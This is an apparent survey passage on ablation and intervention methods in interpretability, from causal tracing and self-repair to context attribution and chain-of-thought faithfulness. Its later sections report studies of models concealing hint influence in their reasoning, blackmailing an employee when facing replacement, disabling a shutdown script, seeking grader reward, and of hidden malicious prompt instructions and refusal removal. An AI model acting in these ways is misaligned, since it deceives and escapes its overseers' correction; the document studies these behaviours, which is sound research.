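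Later work on sparse autoencoders, which re-express a network's activations as combinations of a few out of thousands of learned features, found a similar gap. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compared two ways of predicting whether ablating a feature would raise or lower the model's score for the right answer. In cases where the ablation had any effect, gradients predicted the direction correctly 91 to 97 percent of the time, and linear probes only 17 to 35 percent. The probes did worse than guessing, perhaps because a probe that reads only the last token predicts no change for a feature that is active only at earlier tokens.

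Guo and colleagues also prove that you generally can't determine what an intervention will do by observing a model on natural prompts. Prompts vary the activations only in certain directions, and an edit may move them in a direction that no prompt does.

### Where a language model keeps a fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues used patching to find where a language model holds a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Their method, causal tracing, works as follows:

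1. Run the model on "The Space Needle is in the city of" and save its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the tokens for "The Space Needle", so that it no longer gives the right answer.
3. Repeat the noisy run with some of the saved activations restored, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" comes back.

In one such test, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001 with the noise. If restoring an activation raised it to 0.600, the tracing effect would be (0.600 − 0.001)/(0.923 − 0.001), or about 65 percent. Researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together.

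On average, the effects pointed to feed-forward modules in the early and middle layers, at the last token of the subject. Meng and colleagues also built ROME, an editing method that changes the weights of one such module to replace a fact with a falsehood. Edits worked best at the last subject token and in the middle layers, which matched the tracing results. They took this as confirmation that they understood where and how the model stores facts.

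In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for individual facts instead of on average. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, completes correctly. Tracing located many of these facts in layers outside the range that ROME and a related method edit, yet the edits still worked. The correlation between the tracing effect and the success of the edit was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers.

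They also found that the choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7 percent of the variation in editing success, and that adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8 percent.

One reason for caution is that the edits nearly always worked, which left little variation to predict. ROME's average score was above 96 percent at every layer tested except the last. But the result held for other measures of success, such as whether an edit carried over to paraphrases. It also held for four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It helped prediction most clearly when the edit had to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt, which is very close to what causal tracing does.

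Hase and colleagues interpret causal tracing as showing which activations carry a fact during a run, while editing depends on where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. They therefore don't conclude that causal tracing is wrong. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to, so an edit in one layer can override information from others. They find this hypothesis puzzling too, because transformers usually stop working properly if we rearrange their layers.

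Successful editing is therefore weak evidence for a claim about location, although many earlier studies used it to confirm such claims. Hase and colleagues tested only short factual prompts and fairly small models, so the relationship could differ for other kinds of prompts or larger models.

### Self-repair

When researchers ablate part of a language model, other parts often seem to make up for the loss. In a 2022 study of how GPT-2 completes sentences with the right person's name, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that ablating the main attention heads made "backup" heads contribute more. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues saw whole layers compensate for one another in a larger model, Chinchilla 7B, and named this the Hydra effect.

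Self-repair makes an ablation score too small. The weights stay fixed, as in the Space Invaders network, so any compensation must come from rules that the network already had. The word "repair" is misleading if it suggests that these rules change after the damage.

Suppose one component adds 3 to the score for the right answer, and a later component always subtracts a third of whatever the first one adds. The score is 3 − 1 = 2. If we remove the first component, the second has nothing to subtract, and the score is 0. The score falls by only 2, although the first component added 3, because the second component's contribution rises from −1 to 0. The second component follows the same rule in both cases, but this rise of 1 can look like compensation for the missing component.

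In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that this is the usual explanation, and they cite a 2024 study by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda as the most systematic earlier work. Rushing and Nanda attributed self-repair partly to the rescaling step before the model's output and partly to late neurons that oppose an earlier head's effect and do so less when that head is removed. They concluded that the process was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

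A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on after damage from one that responds in proportion to its input. If the first component's contribution in the example were instead halved to 1.5, a proportional component would subtract 0.5, while one that changes only after complete failure would still subtract 1.

Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the intervention, which they call the dose. They gave four language models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, they found one or two "core" neurons that accounted for between 52.7 and 56.6 percent of the preference for the right answer. If a core neuron has the activation *a*(*x*) for one statement and *a*(*x*′) for its partner, replacing it with *v* gives the dose

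λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / (*a*(*x*′) − *a*(*x*)),

where *m* is halfway between the two activations. A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the value for the partner statement. For the unit with activations of 12 and 10, zero ablation is a dose of −11.

Mean ablation can also apply a large dose. If the average activation over the dataset is 11 but one pair has activations of 12.1 and 11.9, setting the activation to the average gives a dose of −10. A researcher who uses a standard ablation therefore applies a dose that they didn't choose and that differs for every pair.

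At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much certain later parts of the network contributed to the right answer. Some of these parts were neurons and others were combinations of units, and they call them all directions. Their proposed law is

*E*(λ) = own + γλ,

where *E* is a direction's contribution, "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and the slope γ is fixed. With a positive slope, the direction passes on the core's signal, and they call it a relay. With a negative slope, it is a counterweight, which contributes more as the core's signal weakens.

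| Slope | Directions |
|---|---|
| Negative (counterweights) | 52 |
| Positive (relays) | 16 |
| Not reliably different from zero | 13 |

So 68 of the 81 directions follow the law in the sense that they have a reliable slope. The evidence for a straight-line response comes from a separate test, in which Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the results at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9 percent of the direction's range. Beyond −1, the response levelled off. Slopes also tended to be steeper for directions whose weights were better aligned with the core neuron's output, which supports the claim that the connection existed before any ablation.

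Many of these directions oppose the right answer in the untouched model, as the word "counterweight" suggests. One neuron in the Qwen model contributed −5.7 before the ablation and reached +8.7 as the ablation became stronger. But a direction can have a negative slope without opposing the right answer in the untouched model. A direction with *E* = 1 − λ contributes nothing at a dose of 1 and contributes 1 at a dose of 0, much like a backup. Such a direction has no opposition to release, and only its sensitivity to the core is "already present".

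The proposed law also covers much less than self-repair in general. Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task and chose directions that write words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays applies only to this selection. They also tested the GPT-2 heads from Wang's study. Seven of the ten heads that their intervention could affect followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. These results make a good case that some well-known examples of self-repair involve no special response to damage, but they don't show that all compensation works this way.

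### Cues that spread through the network

An ablation can also fail because it comes too late. *Inference Dynamics* studies image classifiers that rely on misleading cues, such as a water background when identifying waterbirds. At each layer in turn, the experiment replaces the activations at the cue's location with those from the matched image without the cue, and measures

*W* = (score with the cue − score after the replacement) / (score with the cue − score without the cue).

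A value near 1 means the replacement undoes the cue's whole effect. *W* is usually high in early layers, then falls and stays low in later ones, a change the paper calls lock-in. Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93 percent of the image pairs in which removing the cue had lowered the score enough to study. It typically began about 60 percent of the way through the network, though the starting point varied considerably from image to image.

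This experiment leaves the cue in the photograph and removes only its trace at one location, although the paper's title says that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed". By the later layers, information about the cue has spread elsewhere. Some of this spread is unavoidable in a vision transformer that takes its answer from a separate summary token, because the image tokens must pass their information to that token at some point. The result is still a useful warning, because ablating the background's location only in a late layer would give a score near zero for a cue that the classifier relies on heavily.

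The paper's editing method, Evidence Reset, acts before lock-in. A small trained program picks the layer and estimates the cue-free activations, so the user doesn't need a matched image. The table gives each method's accuracy on the group of images it handled worst, such as those whose background suggests the wrong label.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
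| Editing the cue out of the image | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Resetting at the best single layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Evidence Reset | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Resetting activations produces most of the gain, and choosing the layer separately for each image adds two to three points. The user must already know what the cue is and where it appears, so the method can only correct a fault that is already known.

### When several internal explanations fit

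Experiments inside a network can rule out explanations that input ablation can't, but more than one may still remain. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes a component's indirect effect from the claim that the component is *the* location of a mechanism. The indirect effect has one correct value, because we know the model and the intervention exactly, but it doesn't establish the claim about location, since another route might be enough on its own.

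A network may spread a concept over many units, so researchers often patch a direction, which is one weighted combination of units, instead of whole units. *Causal Abstraction* defines a version of Geiger's test for such patches, called the distributed interchange intervention. In 2023, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues warned that patching a direction can activate a route that the network doesn't normally use.

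A small example shows how. Suppose a network outputs *r* + 2*w*, where *r* copies the input and *w* is always 0. A third unit, *u*, also copies the input but has no connection to the output. We run the network on input 0 and patch in values from a run on input 1:

| What we patch | *u* | *w* | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both *u* and *w* | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the direction in which *u* and *w* rise together | ½ | ½ | 1 |

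*u* never affects the output, and *w* never varies in ordinary operation. Yet the last patch changes the output exactly as if the input had been 1, so the direction seems to be where the network represents its input. Patching both units in full reveals the problem here. It is unsettled how often this happens in practice, and Ahmad and colleagues note that other researchers have contested the warning.

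A second problem is that a behaviour may have more than one circuit, meaning a small set of components that reproduces it when everything else is ablated. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues searched small networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, even for networks with random weights. Requiring a circuit to be both accurate and as small as possible still left many candidates. This is strong evidence that finding one good circuit doesn't rule out others, though exhaustive search is possible only in small networks.

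Geiger's test has a similar weakness if we allow any rule for matching activations to the algorithm's values. In the addition example, the rule could work out all three inputs from the activations, do the addition itself, and choose new activations that produce the required output. The matching rule would then be carrying out the algorithm, and the network would not have to follow it. Denis Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction can produce explanations this way even for random networks. Geiger and colleagues' original experiments swapped whole activations at fixed locations, which allows much less freedom in choosing the matching rule.

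### Proposed remedies

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns its comparison with random networks into a statistical test. If *B* is the number of random networks, the test gives

*p* = (1 + the number of random networks that score at least as well) / (*B* + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the test can take fairly little compute. In one experiment, probes seemed to find parts of speech in every layer of BERT, but only the middle layers did better than random networks. The comparison removes findings that don't depend on training. It can't be used to choose between two circuits that both do better than the random networks, and in that case the paper recommends reporting every explanation that still fits.

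Another approach is to improve the search for components that matter together. Testing every combination of GPT-2's 144 heads would take more than 10⁴³ runs. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) instead learns a ranking of components. At each training step, the method picks a random number *k*, keeps roughly the top *k* components as they are, and moves the rest towards their values from another input. It then adjusts the ranking so that the top components better preserve the original answer.

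This method leads a public benchmark for finding circuits with a score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. But a circuit that favoured the right answer as strongly as the full model does would score about 1. The chosen components favour it much more strongly than the full model, probably because the ranking leaves out components that oppose it, which are also part of how the model works. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark's measure has no upper limit, and they add a second measure that only records whether the right answer still beats the alternative.

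The rankings can still be useful for editing. Arora and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which had been trained to refuse harmful requests, and restored 1 percent of its weights to their values from before that training. This removed the refusals and preserved the model's other abilities.

Researchers can also train a network to use a mechanism they have chosen. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) turns interchange interventions into a training method. The method swaps activations between inputs and adjusts the weights until the outputs match those of a chosen algorithm after the same swap. An engineer who trains a network this way knows which algorithm it should follow and where to look for each intermediate value. Researchers still have to discover the algorithm in a model that was trained in the ordinary way.

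## Ablating prompts and written reasoning in language models

Most people who use a language model can't see its activations, but they can change its prompt. A prompt often contains more than a question, such as a dozen search results or a long report, and someone checking the answer may want to know which sentences led to it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem context attribution and distinguishes it from the citations chatbots write, which are supposed to point to text that supports a statement. If a model makes a false statement because it misread a sentence, that sentence caused the statement, but nothing in the prompt supports it.

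Ablation needs a number to subtract, and a language model outputs text. Cohen-Wang and colleagues keep the original response *R* fixed and calculate how likely the model would be to produce it from an edited prompt:

*f*(*v*) = p(*R* | the sentences kept in *v*, the question),

where *v* has a 1 for each sentence we keep and a 0 for each one we delete. This is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each given the tokens before it. A single run of the model is enough to calculate it, and the model doesn't have to write a new response.

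### ContextCite

The ContextCite method works as follows:

1. Pick a random subset of the source sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Delete the other sentences and calculate *f*(*v*).
3. Convert the result to log odds, *g*(*v*) = log[*f*(*v*)/(1 − *f*(*v*))], which can take any value, whereas a probability has to stay between 0 and 1.
4. Repeat this at least 32 times.
5. Find the weights *w* and the constant *b* that minimise the average of [*g*(*v*) − *b* − Σ *w*_i*v*_i]², plus a penalty λ Σ |*w*_i|.

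The weight *w*_i is the attribution score of sentence *i*. The penalty sets most weights to exactly zero, which is appropriate because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. It also greatly reduces computation. In one example, the method needed 32 runs for a context of 98 sentences. Without a penalty, 32 measurements could not determine 98 weights.

ContextCite closely resembles LIME, but it gives every subset the same importance, however many sentences are missing. Ignoring the penalty, a weight is therefore the average effect of adding a sentence to a context missing about half of the others. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the response has probability 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if neither is.

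| Sentences kept | Probability | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Only one | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 |

Deleting one sentence at a time gives each sentence a score of 0, as it does for the two words in the OR filter. The fitted weights are 2.2 for each sentence. If only one sentence had stated the fact, its weight would have been 4.4, so the weight is split equally between the copies.

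Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions and summarised news articles. With 32 runs per response, it matched or beat attention weights, gradients, text similarity and single deletions at finding the sentences whose removal made the response least likely. Attention did almost as well for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. These tests favour ContextCite because they measure the effect of deletions, and ContextCite is fitted to deletions. In a more convincing test, the researchers planted the cause themselves by hiding malicious instructions in the source text. When the instructions changed the response, ContextCite ranked them first more than 95 percent of the time.

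### Cheaper ways to predict an ablation

Thirty-two extra runs for every response is still expensive. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, introduced a faster successor called AT2. A transformer calculates attention weights anyway, and some attention heads are much better guides than others to which text matters. AT2 gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source by

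score = Σ θ_head × (the head's attention to the source while the model writes the response).

To learn the coefficients, the researchers ran 32 random ablations on each of 2,000 training examples and adjusted θ until the scores predicted the results. This took about 64,000 runs, but it only has to be done once per model. Scoring a new response then takes less than half the time of a single run, and the scores are about as good as those fitted separately to each response using many ablations. Averaging attention over all the heads did much worse. This fits both sides of the earlier dispute over attention, because attention weights do contain information about what the output depends on, but ablations are needed to find out which ones to trust. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach to score regions of an image while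 a model is still reasoning about it, up to 117 times faster than gradient-based methods.

AT2 offers no guarantee that its predictions are right for an unfamiliar prompt. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, provide one for single deletions. Instead of deleting a token outright, they fade it by an amount between 0 and 1, and write the output as a constant, plus a term for each token, plus terms for pairs, triples and so on. One backward pass gives the single-token terms exactly. Random combinations of fadings give estimates of the rest, and the few tokens with the most uncertain estimates get an actual deletion. If the larger terms shrink fast enough, a condition that Liaw and colleagues call stability, then the number of runs needed for an error of about ε is proportional to

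√log(1/ε) / ε.

This expression doesn't depend on the length of the prompt. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 takes roughly 14 times as many runs, though never more than one run per token. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method of the same general kind can do better. Their experiments on a model with a billion weights were consistent with stability, but whether it holds for much larger models is an open question. The algorithm reduces the number of runs needed to estimate the effects of single deletions, but it doesn't change what those deletions measure, so two copies of a fact would still score close to 0.

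### Copies in the prompt and facts in memory

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined questions about long reports, financial filings and papers. About a fifth of the questions depended on a fact that the document repeated outside the officially marked evidence. The researchers then masked the evidence in documents with such copies and asked four models the questions again. Between 41 and 56 percent of the answers that had been correct stayed correct when only the marked passage was hidden, but were no longer correct when every copy was hidden. Hiding only the marked passage would therefore make these answers seem not to depend on the fact. The estimates come from only 25 to 32 questions per model, which weren't a random sample, but the effect was large in all four models.

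ContextCite's scores fit the example above. When a copy was present, the marked passage received about a third of the score it received without one, and all the copies together received about as much as a single passage with no copies. Yuan and colleagues point out that even masking every copy shows only that the answer depends on the fact, not which copy the model used.

The model's weights can also hold a copy, which remains when text is deleted from the prompt. In *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) give the example of a programming question. The prompt includes documentation that answers it, but the model learned the same answer in training, so removing the documentation changes nothing and the documentation scores close to 0. They used ContextCite and three other methods to rank passages before and after models were trained on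 some of the source material. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical.

Trinh and colleagues call such attributions unfaithful because they think a passage that supports the answer should keep its score regardless of what else the model knows. That standard is reasonable for a citation but not for an edit claim, because deleting the passage does have less effect once the model knows the answer. A low score doesn't show that the answer came from memory, since the passage and the memory may each have been enough to produce it.

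*Cited but Unused* (2026) tested that inference by using attribution scores to predict whether a claim came from the passage or from the model's memory. ContextCite scored 0.507 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Single deletions scored 0.541 to 0.667 across six models, and deleting the whole context scored 0.619 to 0.751.

### Hints that change the answer

A chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer, can leave out things that influenced that answer. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added a feature to the prompt that favoured a particular answer, for example by arranging the worked examples so that the correct option was always (A). The models' answers moved towards the favoured option, but their explanations gave other reasons and did not mention the added feature.

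In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on models trained to write long chains of thought. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential if the model switched to that wrong answer, and a second language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The table covers the five hints that consisted of added text.

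| The hint | Answers that moved | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Tags in the prompt give this as the answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by breaking into the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

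Individual models acknowledged between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the influential hints. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent, nearly twice the rate that Chen and colleagues had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement. Classifying the same 10,276 responses with a different procedure raised the overall rate from 69.7 to 82.6 percent, so the rate depends on how the responses are classified as well as on the model and the hints.

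Young also searched for keywords and found them in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler possible explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning, whatever it is about.

### What a silent change of answer shows

Suppose a model answers B, then answers C when we add a professor's opinion in favour of C to the prompt, and its reasoning never mentions the professor. If the model has no randomness, adding the opinion changed the answer. The reasoning left out something that made a difference, so it isn't a complete list of what influenced the answer.

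We don't know that the content of the hint caused the switch. If the model was almost equally likely to answer B or C, any change to the prompt might have switched its answer. Testing an irrelevant sentence of the same length, or a hint in favour of D, would help to exclude this. To show that the model concealed the hint's influence, we would also need evidence that it could have reported it. Nor do we know that the written reasoning was irrelevant. The hint may have changed the answer directly, or it may have led the model to write a different argument, which then produced the answer.

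Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, separated these routes by measuring direct and indirect effects, as Vig and colleagues had done, but they changed the written reasoning instead of a neuron or attention head. For example, the probability of the hinted answer might be 0.1 with the original question and reasoning. If adding the hint while keeping the original reasoning raises it to 0.3, the direct effect is 0.2. If leaving out the hint but swapping in the reasoning that the model wrote with it raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.5, the indirect effect is 0.4, even if the new reasoning never mentions a professor.

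For the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models tested, on all three sets of questions. Whether the direct or indirect effect was larger depended on the model and the questions. So reasoning that doesn't mention the hint can still carry part of the hint's influence. This counts against the view that such reasoning is only a justification added afterwards, but reasoning shaped by an unmentioned hint can still badly mislead a reader.

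Zaman and Srivastava also argue that many explanations that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They had the models write up to 128 chains of thought per question and calculated the chance that at least one of *k* would mention the hint. With the professor hint, this chance reached almost 0.9 for one model at *k* = 16 but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints in tags or visual marks, extra attempts made little difference. These results are hard to interpret because only 36 percent of the mentions the judge reported were real, and more attempts create more chances for error. The flat results for the other hints suggest that such errors don't fully explain the rise with the professor hint. Still, a possible mention in another explanation doesn't help someone who reads only one.

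Inserted hints are also unusual. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithful reasoning without them, by asking pairs of yes-or-no questions that can't both be answered yes, such as "Is A larger than B?" and "Is B larger than A?" If a model answers yes to both and argues differently each time, it probably favoured at least one answer for a reason other than the argument it gave. The paper found such cases even in models trained to reason at length, though less often than in other models.

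METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recommends a less demanding standard in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad that helps a model with long or difficult tasks, not as a full account of the model's thinking, and asks whether the scratchpad contains enough for a developer to notice dangerous behaviour. A model that can follow a simple hint without using the scratchpad may still need it to plan something complicated.

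### Cutting and corrupting the reasoning

Whether a model needs its notes is something we can test by ablation, with the written reasoning as the input. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Tamera Lanham and colleagues changed the reasoning in several ways and checked whether the model's answer changed:

- They cut it off early and made the model answer at once.
- They inserted a mistake into one step and let the model continue from there.
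- They reworded it without changing its meaning.
- They replaced it with meaningless filler.

If the answer stays the same when the reasoning is cut short, the model didn't need the rest to reach it. If a mistake in one step carries through to the answer, the model was using that step. Rewording the reasoning tests whether its exact phrasing contains a hidden message, and replacing it with filler tests whether the model benefits just from having more tokens to process.

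The results depended heavily on the task. The reasoning changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on some sets of school science questions, but more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems. In one family of models, those with 13 billion weights depended on their reasoning more than smaller or larger ones did. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* tested whether this pattern holds for other families. It found that the measure, once adjusted for models' preferences for particular answer letters, closely follows the models' accuracy, so it may reflect their ability more than how honestly they explain their answers.

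An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, as a zero ablation score always is. The model may have worked out the answer before it started writing, or it may normally use the text but be able to work out the answer silently without it. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that hadn't mentioned a hint and replaced each one entirely with three dots. The answer changed more than 20 percent of the time in many settings, and 60 percent of the time in one. Answers could therefore depend on written reasoning that left out the hint, so testing whether the text mentions a hint is different from testing whether the answer depends on the text.

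### Writing the rest again

Cutting off the reasoning can also make an important early decision seem unimportant. In a long solution, the choice of approach may determine everything that follows, but a model forced to answer immediately after choosing hasn't done the calculation yet, so its guesses will be poor.

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, instead let the model carry on writing. To test a sentence *S*, they went back to the point just before it and had the model write the rest of the solution 100 times. They did the same starting just after *S*. In the first set, they kept only the solutions that began with a sentence different in meaning from *S*, because a solution that begins by restating *S* doesn't show what happens without it. The importance of *S* is then

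*D*_KL = Σ *p*′(*a*) log[*p*′(*a*)/*p*(*a*)],

where the sum runs over the possible final answers *a*, *p*′ is their distribution without *S*, and *p* is their distribution with it.

One of their problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, which would give 20, but the first 6 is 0110 in binary and its leading zero is dropped, so the right answer is 19. Suppose that after the sentence "Let me check this by converting to decimal", the model answers 19 in 80 percent of its solutions and 20 in the rest, and that without the sentence it answers 19 in 30 percent and 20 in the rest. The importance of the sentence is then 0.3 log(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 log(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be 0 if the model gave each answer equally often with and without the sentence.

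They applied this to 20 solutions by a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 14 billion weights. The solutions averaged 144 sentences and covered ten mathematics problems that the model got right between a quarter and three quarters of the time. Forcing an immediate answer made calculations look most important. Having the model rewrite the rest of the solution gave the highest scores to sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the answer yet follow so predictably from the plan that the model would write it again if we removed it.

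Bogdan and colleagues compared these results with an experiment inside the network, in which they blocked all attention to one sentence and measured the effect on later ones. The effects agreed with those from rewriting in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Perfect agreement was unlikely because rewriting includes effects that pass through other sentences, and blocking attention mostly doesn't. The correlation is better evidence for the general idea than for the score of any particular sentence.

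*Thought Branches* (2025) explains why having the model rewrite its reasoning is better than editing it by hand. A sentence inserted by a researcher is usually one the model would not have written there, so the input is off-distribution and the model may ignore or correct the sentence. Researchers can instead have the model write many continuations and select one with the desired property. In decision-making tasks, hand edits had smaller and less stable effects than selected continuations.

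Removed ideas also tend to come back. If we delete "I should check this", the model may decide to check two sentences later, and the deletion will seem to have had no effect. *Thought Branches* therefore keeps rewriting until the idea is absent from the whole solution, and defines the idea's resilience as the number of interventions needed. Important plans were hard to remove, but removing them completely had large effects. The returning idea is like a backup cause, except that it appears in the text, where we can see it and remove it too.

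### Testing for motives

In some test scenarios, a model acting as an office assistant learns that it is about to be replaced, writes in its reasoning that it needs to preserve itself, and blackmails an employee. *Thought Branches* had models rewrite their reasoning from such sentences onwards and found that statements about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model resorted to blackmail. The stated motive was therefore a poor explanation of the decision, at least at the level of the text. The model might still have had the motive without writing it down, so researchers also have to vary the situation.

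Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) ablated prompts in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, had given models a series of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down. Some models disabled the shutdown script and finished the problems, which looked like resistance to being switched off. But the models had also been told to complete the problems, and the prompt didn't make clear whether that instruction took priority over allowing the shutdown.

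Rajamanoharan and Nanda added a statement to the prompt that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the task. The resistance then disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro and in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. This rules out a drive for self-preservation strong enough to override a clear instruction in that setting, but the models could still have a weaker preference that affects the decision only when the instructions conflict. One way to test for that would be to keep the ambiguity but have the script shut down something other than the model. The result doesn't extend to every model. Palisade's later paper, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), reports that several newer models sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when the prompt explicitly told them not to.

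Changing the instructions can't distinguish motives that lead to the same behaviour under every instruction. During training, a grader scores a model's responses, and it normally rewards whatever the developers and users want. A model that tries to help people and a model that tries to score well will then act alike. To separate the two, Højmark and colleagues (July 2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, changed what the model believed. They taught versions of o3, taken from successive stages of a training run without safety training, that the grader rewards one thing while users or developers want another. Later versions were more likely to do what they had been taught the grader rewards.

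If a model were only trying to satisfy its users, believing that the grader wants something else should not change how it acts. Since the versions come from one run, the trend is also unlikely to come from differences between unrelated models. A model could make the same choice because it prefers one of the two actions, but an experimenter can rule that out by swapping which action the grader is supposed to want. Later versions may also have learned the new facts about the grader more thoroughly than earlier ones, which is harder to rule out. To check, the experimenter would have to measure how firmly each version held both beliefs, separately from how it acted on them.
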